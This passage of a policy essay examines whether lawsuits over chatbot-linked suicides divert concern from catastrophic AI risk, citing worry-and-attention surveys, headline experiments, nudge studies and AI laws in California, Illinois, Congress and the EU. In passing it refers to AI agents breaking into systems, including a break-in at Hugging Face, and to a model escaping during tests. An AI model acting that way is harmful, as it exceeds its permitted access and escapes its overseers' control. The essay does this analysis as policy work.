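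To test these ideas, researchers have to separate worry from attention. Worry is how concerned people say they are about a threat when asked. Attention is how much they read about it, talk about it or search for it. A mother with a sick child may go a month without thinking about climate change and still tell a pollster that it worries her as much as ever.

### Climate change during the pandemic

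Researchers were able to test both ideas at once during the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic is a better comparison for the diversion claim than most, because an immediate threat arrived while people were already concerned about a slower one.

Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, studied the United States, Italy and China. An earlier presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes a dataset of about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, most of them from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020. As Covid-19 took up more of the news and Twitter, climate change and terrorism took up less, but worry about them did not fall. People who grew more worried about Covid-19 tended to grow more worried about climate change as well. A draft of the paper also reported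 that greater worry about Covid-19 was associated with more support for climate policies.

As people wrote more about the pandemic, they also wrote more about the economy and unemployment, presumably because Covid-19 was damaging both. Whether chatbot lawsuits take attention from long-run AI risks may therefore depend on whether people see a connection between the two.

A British study found similar results. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a strict lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose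 climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

Over the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell sharply, from 0.145% to 0.064%. If people stuck at home tweeted more about everything else, that share would fall even if they wrote just as many tweets about climate.

The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh read the Twitter evidence differently. They found that as Covid-19 cases rose, tweets about climate change became less frequent, less fearful and less angry. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* presents this as support for the finite pool of worry hypothesis. But the people who kept tweeting about the climate in 2020 may have differed from those who stopped, so the tone of the remaining tweets is a poor guide to how worried people were overall. A 2025 review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*,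 calls the evidence on the hypothesis mixed. The surveys seem more trustworthy on worry because they asked people directly, and they suggest that a new threat takes attention from an old one without greatly reducing worry about it.

If concern about AI works the same way, a wave of lawsuits would leave people roughly as worried about catastrophe as before, but they might talk about it less. That could still do harm if lawmakers act on what voters are talking about.

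### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI itself. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, recruited 10,800 people for three online studies between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

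In each study, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

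Participants then rated whether AI could cause each of several possible effects, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed those ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses and some would look true by chance.

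| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
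| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would be significant | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the last seven changes is negative, the direction expected if existential-risk headlines distracted people from immediate harms. That decrease did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in that study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

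The experiments can't rule out a small distraction effect. The margin of error for the last row is about plus or minus 0.3 points, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, so the true effect could be a fall of up to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments also don't establish that worry about one risk increases worry about another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online commentary on the results, claims that the existential-risk headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. That is true of the first study, but the increases in the later ones were small enough to be due to chance.

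All of this concerns the reverse claim. Testing the diversion claim would mean checking whether people who read about immediate harms became less concerned about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi collected the necessary ratings and chart them for every group, but their article doesn't estimate this effect because they set out to test the reverse hypothesis. Still, their main finding makes the general idea of a fixed supply of worry about AI less plausible.

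No group read about liability. A headline about a jury making a company pay for its biased hiring software may have a quite different effect on how much more readers want done than a headline about the bias alone, because readers also learn that somebody is dealing with the problem.

The experiments also measured opinions minutes after people had read a few headlines. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts them as evidence that concern about one risk does not distract individuals from another, but considers it an open question whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

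### Attention after the warnings of 2023

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, noticed that people were very confidently asserting or denying, with hardly any data, the reverse claim that concern about long-run AI risks distracts from present-day harms. He gathered the evidence he could find, including data on attention and funding from the months after the pause letter and the extinction statement.

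Google searches for the best-known critics of present-day AI harms, and for the organisations they worked with, mostly held steady or rose during and after the burst of media coverage about extinction risk. Several of the critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before. Grunewald estimated how searches about extinction risk affected searches on other AI topics, assuming that general interest in AI was the only thing driving both. For most topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. For each standard deviation increase in searches about extinction risk, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount.

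Funding showed no sign of falling either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford also increased its yearly funding for Gebru's institute. Grunewald pointed out that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so these figures rule out only a sudden collapse.

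He called each piece of evidence weak on its own, which seems fair. General interest in AI was surging that year and could have hidden a modest distraction effect. The data also end well before the chatbot lawsuits. Interest in extinction fell after peaking that spring. If attention to long-run risk fades within months anyway, a later decline during a wave of lawsuits would not show that the lawsuits caused it.

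### Are nearer harms a way in?

Search data from the period of the lawsuits suggest that attention to present-day harms and long-run risks can rise together. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide", "AI extinction" and "AI regulation". Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, with the news about Adam Raine, and searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose, after staying close to zero even when the extinction statement came out.

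The jump came when Raine's parents sued, four months after he died. An earlier peak came in October 2024, when Sewell Setzer's mother sued, eight months after his death. Without the lawsuits, far fewer people might have heard about either boy.

A lawsuit also gives the public a particular person to think about, whereas a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no identifiable victims. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which every story about harm from AI raised readers' concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones because readers found them more vivid.

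Trippenbach and three co-authors, two of them at the Seismic Foundation, want to mobilise the public on AI risk and tested which messages would do so. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18. Participants picked the message in each set that would do most to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one that would do least. The list had three messages on each of six themes. Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

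This method forces people to choose, so the scores are relative. Each time people choose a message about jobs, they pass over three others, and one of the six themes must rank last even if all six move people to act. The ranking therefore doesn't show that concern about jobs reduces concern about extinction. The middling score for weapons of mass destruction also suggests that people can respond to a catastrophic risk when they can picture it.

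The important question for the diversion claim is whether someone who signs a petition about children and chatbots will also support rules on catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think she could help bring them about. They note that campaigners and politicians eventually combined the once separate causes of air quality, biodiversity and energy security into environmental policy. In their view, outrage over suicides could likewise lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which governments could later extend to larger dangers.

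They did not test this, because their survey recorded which messages people found persuasive, not what those people thought about loss of control afterwards. They also acknowledge that the campaign could stop at parental controls or content warnings that pacify the public and leave governments no better prepared. For example, a parent who asked for an age check and got one may not want to go on to campaign for the containment of AI agents.

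Concern about present-day harms could also do damage even if attention weren't limited, because politicians could dismiss one concern that they associate with another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that disputes over AI ethics have made "safety" a toxic word for the American administration and many people in Congress, some of whom would otherwise listen to warnings about extinction. But this is its author's impression of Washington, and it concerns ethics campaigns rather than lawsuits, which politicians of both parties have supported.

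### When a small step replaces a larger one

An age check might satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded more, and climate policy offers a close parallel. Governments can discourage carbon emissions with a tax, which works but costs people money. They can also use a nudge, such as signing customers up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. Some economists feared that cheap nudges would reduce support for the tax. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) recall that the only source anyone could cite for this fear was an opinion article, so they ran six experiments.

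In the first experiment, some of the 201 participants decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton or do nothing. The rest could introduce the tax, a green energy nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 15 percentage points lower in the second group, even though they could choose both policies. Later experiments changed the description of the tax, the type of nudge and the order of the questions.

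| Experiment | Support for the carbon tax alone, or before the nudge | With the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first test | 72% | 63% |
| Description stresses the tax's cost | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge, costly tax | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement savings nudge, costly tax | 44% | 44% |
| Tax question first or nudge question first | 61% | 43% |
| The same, with graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
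| Final test | 70% | 60% |

The second, third and last of these drops could each be chance on its own, but the results together are strong. The graduates' results are especially relevant because more than half of them had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies.

The final test also found two ways to remove the effect. Participants had tended to rate the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. When Hagmann and colleagues told some of them that the nudge would do little by itself, support for the tax was 72%, about the same as when nobody had mentioned the nudge first. Telling people that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well. Support for the nudge did not fall. Carnegie Mellon University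 quotes Ho as concluding that governments can use nudges safely if they set realistic expectations.

Developer liability could reduce support for compulsory testing for catastrophic risk, just as the nudge reduced support for the carbon tax. One reason to doubt this is that a nudge towards saving for retirement didn't reduce support for the carbon tax, because it addressed a different problem. If people think of chatbot deaths as a matter of child safety and runaway agents as a matter of national security, a verdict on one shouldn't satisfy them about the other, but it might if they think of both as "the AI problem". Seeing the two as connected lets worry spread from present-day harms to long-run risks, but it also makes people more likely to treat a remedy for one as a remedy for both.

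Research on people's own behaviour has found similar effects, though not consistently. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, found that people who had just reported the energy they saved at home were less likely to support government action. He thinks they felt that enough progress was under way. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who first read about the importance of individual action showed less support for climate policy for farming.

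By contrast, *Moderating spillover* (2021) reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, such as when the policy was described as costly for individuals and not for industry. Rules on AI testing put their direct costs on a few large companies, so they may be fairly safe from this kind of crowding out, unless those companies persuade the public that the rules will lead to higher prices or lost jobs.

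Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies*, recommends presenting a small action as a step towards a larger goal. Lawyers and campaigners who win a case against an AI company over a suicide could do this by saying that the company has paid for one failure, but that nobody yet checks its next model for worse ones.

### A test for developer liability

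No published experiment seems to have tested whether news of developer liability changes support for rules on catastrophic risk. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by randomly assigning participants to four groups and giving each group a different article. Participants would then say how worried they were about loss of control, and whether they supported a law requiring outside experts to test advanced models for that risk before release. The table uses invented figures to show how participants might answer the second question.

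| Article | Support for the testing law |
|---|---|
| An unrelated subject | 50% |
| A death linked to a chatbot | 58% |
| The same death, and a court orders the developer to pay | 52% |
| The same death and court order, plus a statement that the order does nothing about loss of control | 59% |

In this example, news of the death raises support by eight points, and news of the payment then lowers it by six. Whether that counts as diversion depends on what people would have heard if nobody could sue. If the death would have been in the news anyway, liability has reduced support from 58% to 52%. But if the public learned of it only because the parents went to court, as may have happened with Setzer and Raine, liability has raised support from 50% to 52%. The last row would show that, as with the nudge, saying honestly what the remedy can't do removes the harm.

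The researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, or around 4,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 58% to 52%. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their third study. A second version could replace the suicide with the break-in at Hugging Face, which people may connect more readily with loss of control.

The researchers should also ask participants whether they support the testing law, and then whether a legislature should pass that law or a liability law this year. Participants can support both laws when answering the first question, but the second makes them choose. A popular liability law will then take support from the testing law even if nobody has become less worried about catastrophe. It would be worth asking legislators' staff both questions, since they may face the second one at work, and asking everyone again a month later, when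 the article is no longer fresh in their minds.

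## Whether lawmakers trade one problem against the other

Even if voters worry about both present-day harms and long-run risks, a legislature could still neglect the long-run risks. A committee could spend so long on chatbots that it never gets to the risk of losing control of AI. Or legislators could give up rules on one kind of harm to win votes for rules on the other. More time for hearings would help only with the first problem.

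### California had time for both

California's lawmakers addressed both present-day harms and catastrophic risks in the same session. In late September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers, according to Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human if a user might think otherwise, and requires their operators to have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. It also lets injured users sue. That same year, California barred defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, a rule set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025).

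The order of events also counts against the idea that liability suits divert lawmakers from long-run risks. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, in September 2024, a month before the first lawsuit over a teenager's death involving a chatbot. He signed SB 53, a milder bill on the same subject, a month after Adam Raine's parents filed a similar suit against OpenAI. The milder terms probably explain SB 53's success better than the lawsuits do, but the lawsuits clearly didn't prevent it from becoming law.

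Earlier versions of SB 53 and SB 243 would each have required independent audits, but both bills lost that requirement before they passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). If lawmakers had been trading one problem against the other, one bill might have kept its audits while the other lost them. The committee suggests that both lost them because nobody had settled who was qualified to audit an AI system or by what standards.

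New York also has a law of each kind. But California's legislature sits for most of the year, while Texas's normally meets for 140 days every two years. A crowded calendar is a more serious problem in Texas, and California's experience provides little evidence about it.

Counting bills by subject, instead of looking at a few states, would not show whether chatbot bills take time away from catastrophic risk, because no count can show what legislators would have done with that time otherwise. Most bills also die without a hearing, so the number introduced measures interest better than time spent. If a state's legislators introduce 40 bills on chatbots in a year and two on catastrophic risk, many of the 40 may be near copies of each other that took little time to write. For example, a New Jersey bill from October 2026 that would make chatbot companies strictly liable for injuries to users came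 from a model text by consumer and child-advocacy groups, National Law Review reports. Having only two bills on catastrophic risk need not mean neglect either, because few companies train the most advanced models, and one good law in one large state can reach most of them.

### Congress has passed neither

Congress is harder to judge because both kinds of bill have stalled there. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, after Senate testimony from parents of two teenagers who had died. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers under federal law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. A year later Congress had yet to pass any federal AI law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, so a liability law can't have taken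 the place of a law on catastrophic risk.

By mid-September 2026, the House had one week left before a break that would last until after the November elections. Nearly all the bills that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists as under discussion concern advanced AI. The Frontier Act would have outside organisations assess developers and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill would require a way to shut advanced systems down, and a third would have a federal agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill that would ban superintelligence. Lawmakers deciding how to use the remaining week would therefore have been choosing mostly among bills on advanced AI, rather than between those and bills on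 present-day harms.

They also faced opponents who had no interest in liability and would not have been won over by an extra month. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

Two AI proposals appeared on 7 October (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic risk. Under it, a federal standards agency would set requirements for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through loss of control, and independent auditors would check models before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for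 Frontier AI*).

These lawmakers work on both present-day harms and long-run risks. Trahan co-wrote the Frontier Act. She also co-wrote a 269-page draft with binding duties for the largest developers (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Cantwell's framework also covers children and workers, and it calls for legal accountability for foreseeable harm (IANS, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*). Hawley sponsors liability bills as well as the plan for federal tests of advanced models.

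These legislators evidently don't think they have to choose between the two problems, and what they learn from one bill helps with the next. But if the same few offices write most of the bills, the time Trahan's staff spend on the CLAIM Act leaves them less time for the Frontier Act. Her liability draft came three months after the Frontier Act, so it didn't stop her from writing that bill, but it could still reduce the effort she puts into getting it passed.

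Some liability bills also address loss of control, so lawmakers working on them are working on both problems. Under Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, an operator would be liable for hacking damage if it knowingly ran an agent that caused the damage recklessly. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew or "had reason to know" that its agent could hack, according to MeriTalk. Because "had reason to know" is enough, a developer couldn't escape liability by choosing not to test. Attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an attempted hack, so they wouldn't always have to wait for damage.

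Cantwell's approach of putting everything in one package saves time because committees need to take up only one bill. It also lets opponents offer their votes in return for removing a part they dislike.

### A liability shield in Illinois

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, shows what such a trade might look like. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it. *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), from the marketing news site PPC Land, describes this support as a change of approach for a company that had mostly fought off restrictive bills.

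The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It defines a "critical harm" as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

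Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests when releasing the model. The protocol would have to summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would concern it, and how it would respond. The bill set no minimum standard for any of these. A developer could also qualify for this protection by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for advanced models or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

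The table shows what this would have meant for a developer that was careless but not reckless and had published the required documents.

| Harm | Negligence claim without the bill | Negligence claim under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages one user to kill himself | Possible | Possible |
| Agents break into a hospital's computers and do $50 million of damage | Possible | Possible |
| Agents disable a power grid on their own and 99 people die | Possible | Possible |
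| The same, but 100 people die | Possible | Barred |
| A terrorist makes a biological weapon with a model's help and 10,000 people die | Possible | Barred |

If a court valued each death at $10 million, the developer could owe $990 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100.

The shield would have changed less than it seems for the largest disasters, because a developer already has little financial reason to prevent damage it could never pay for. It would have weakened the incentive more for disasters the developer could pay for. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $5 billion of damage, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance. Under ordinary liability, the precaution saves the developer $25 million a year in expected damages, so it buys the precaution. The shield would remove that saving. A developer that knew about the danger and ignored it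 might count as reckless and lose its protection, but that gives developers a reason not to look too closely for dangers.

SB 3444 would have left developers liable for deaths involving chatbots and for small break-ins, but largely shielded them from liability for catastrophes. That is very close to the situation the diversion claim warns about, but the bill's liability shield would have caused it, not the chatbot lawsuits.

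Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Backing Law That Protects It When AI Causes Mass Deaths* that OpenAI said the bill focused on reducing serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology, and that it would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Critics feared that the bill could become a national standard. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns for rules on severe AI risks, saw "no reason existing AI companies should be facing reduced liability". He defended liability even though his group might be expected to see it as a distraction if the diversion claim were right.

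The bill stalled on 22 May, when the state senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The following week both chambers passed a different bill, SB 315, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, as WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports. Under the new law, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, starting in 2028, hire outside auditors every year to check that they comply.

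OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI would have liked a liability shield in exchange for publishing safety documents, but it accepted stricter duties without one. Illinois therefore didn't have to give up liability to get audits. Illinois is only one state, though, and a company may accept a state law more readily if it expects Congress to replace it.

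SB 315 did include a smaller concession. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as with the California and New York laws on advanced models. Someone injured after a developer skipped an audit can't sue for breach of SB 315, though an ordinary negligence claim should still be possible.

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who carried SB 315, had also introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which would make developers liable for defective AI systems. On the same day, a colleague introduced a very similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026). Neither is known to have passed, so if Illinois lawmakers neglected one of the two problems in that session, it was liability.

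### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a similar trade and gradually abandoned it. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a plan for private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have given developers legal protection in court, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". The table shows how that protection changed across four versions of the bill.

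| Version | Effect on a lawsuit over injury or property damage |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certified system's developer is immune |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, but the victim can prove otherwise |
| January 2026 | No protection among the bill's listed provisions |
| Signed September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The first version of California's SB 813, summarised in California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), would have stopped many lawsuits before they began. The second, in California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025), would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. That protection is much weaker than it sounds, because a victim who sues for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless. The presumption would mostly have given the certificate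 extra weight with a jury. Even so, the Appropriations Committee held back that version in May 2025, according to Plural Policy (2025).

The law that Newsom signed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps no real protection for developers. A developer can tell the jury that it passed an audit, but the jury decides how much that matters. Under the law, failing to meet one of the audit standards also doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

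SB 813 doesn't require audits, and removing the shield took away the original reward for volunteering for one. TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill, complained in January that it lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). A careful developer may still want an audit to show juries, insurers or customers, but a careless one can decline. Illinois avoided this problem by making audits compulsory.

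SB 813 also produced a rare case of someone using bills on present-day harms to argue against a broader one. TechNet told the Assembly committee that California was already negotiating audit rules in two other bills, which the committee describes as safety bills for companion chatbots, and that a second system might conflict with them. The argument didn't block SB 813's system for checking AI in general, and the Senate approved the final text by 37 votes to none.

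The two efforts could instead help each other. SB 813 sets up a way to recognise competent auditors, and the same auditors might check both a chatbot company and a developer's plan for catastrophic risk. Sen. Jerry McNerney presented the law as a response to the larger danger. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he said people had learned that week that the most powerful AI systems posed "real threats to humanity".

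### Dean Ball's case for the trade

The policy writer Dean Ball makes the best case for giving up some liability in exchange for oversight. He was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he notes that American judges built much of modern product liability without a vote in any legislature, and that they could do the same for AI. He thinks the results would resemble a casino, with a few enormous awards and nothing for most victims, and could badly damage an industry that has thrived on limited liability.

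Ball also believes that liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. If he is right, a legislature that limits liability gives up little protection against the worst outcomes and may be able to get something more useful in return.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In exchange, people could not sue it in tort over customers' misuse of its models. The paper favours several competing bodies because nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI.

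The protection in Ball's plan is narrower than the one in SB 3444 because it covers only misuse. It would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, since no customer was involved. Suicides linked to chatbots would be harder to classify. OpenAI has told the court that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, and Ball's plan would give developers even more reason to describe a victim's behaviour as misuse.

The plan also depends on the threat of lawsuits. Suppose oversight costs a developer $50 million a year. If the developer expects to pay $30 million a year over misuse, it won't join. If courts become more generous to victims and the expected payments rise to $200 million, joining would save it money. On this view, many successful suits over present-day harms would help with long-run risk, because a legislature could demand more safety work in exchange for protection.

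One problem is that people whom a user injures with a model's help would lose their claim against the company best able to pay, while everyone would share the benefit of better oversight. Private bodies might also compete for developers' business by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but a body that depends on developers to sign up will always have an incentive to please them.

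Ball has considered other trades, such as creating a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration in exchange for limits on liability. In the most unusual, AI systems would negotiate contracts dividing the risk between a developer and its business customers, and participating developers would be shielded from tort claims. He admits that this would not suit catastrophic risks. A reader of his essay objected that the difficult cases involve injured strangers, who have no contract with anyone. Existing contracts aren't encouraging either. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

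### National rules in place of state rules

In Washington, the usual bargaining chip is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senate negotiators were discussing a bill in September 2026 under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and which would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. This would replace state rules on catastrophic risk with a federal one. Whether that is a good deal depends on the federal rule and has little to do with chatbot suits.

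Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, which proposes a similar exchange. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and accept outside evaluation. The government could ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing over $1 billion of damage. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Neither that summary nor AFP's report mentions a liability clause, so the bill apparently lacks the kind of liability shield OpenAI supported in Illinois.

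A carelessly worded federal AI law could bar lawsuits without mentioning them, though. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law stopping states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices also barred many injury suits over devices the federal regulator had approved, because a duty that a court enforces is a requirement too. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft reduces this danger. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, but it expressly preserves generally applicable laws, which should include most tort law.

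Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill comes closest to the trade that people worried about diversion would fear. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would create broad new rights to sue developers and pre-empt certain state AI regulations. Supporters of liability could in principle gain those rights by giving up other state protections. But the draft would let states go further than federal law, and the firm expects many state rules to survive.

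### Europe kept its safety rules and dropped a liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who had to prove that a company was at fault. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk system to hand over evidence. If the provider had breached a relevant duty, the court could often have presumed that the breach led to the harmful output, unless the provider showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

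The revised Product Liability Directive did become law. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it states that software is a product. A person injured by a defective chatbot in the European Union will therefore not face the argument OpenAI is making in California, that ChatGPT is a service. The victim has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely.

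The directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover property or data used solely for work, or purely financial loss. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any business. A European company that suffered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have no claim under the directive. Even an individual victim might fail, because a model that escapes during its developer's own tests may never have been put on the market or into service. Both would have to rely on their country's ordinary fault law, which the withdrawn proposal was meant to support.

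*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, have raised this gap since the break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has replied that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach those duties.

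If one problem has displaced the other in Europe, severe risks have displaced present-day harms, which is the opposite of the diversion claim. The rules on severe risks are in force, and an official treats them as a reason not to add liability. Voss doubts that the Commission is enforcing those rules well enough, including on loss of control, and he is asking for both stronger enforcement and more liability.

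### Which campaigners work together

Lawmakers can more easily trade one problem against the other when campaigners are divided. A politician will find it harder to settle with parents' groups by offering only an age check if those groups are working with people who worry about AI catastrophe.

Child-safety and AI-safety groups have shown some signs of cooperation. By July 2026 the supporters of SB 813 included Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction, which campaign for children, and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Secure AI Project and Encode, another AI-safety group, said they would support the bill if it were changed. Encode wanted the legislature to choose some members of a proposed standards commission, and McNerney agreed, but the final law dropped the commission. The Alliance for Secure AI later joined the child-safety group Heat Initiative in the November suit against five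 AI companies.

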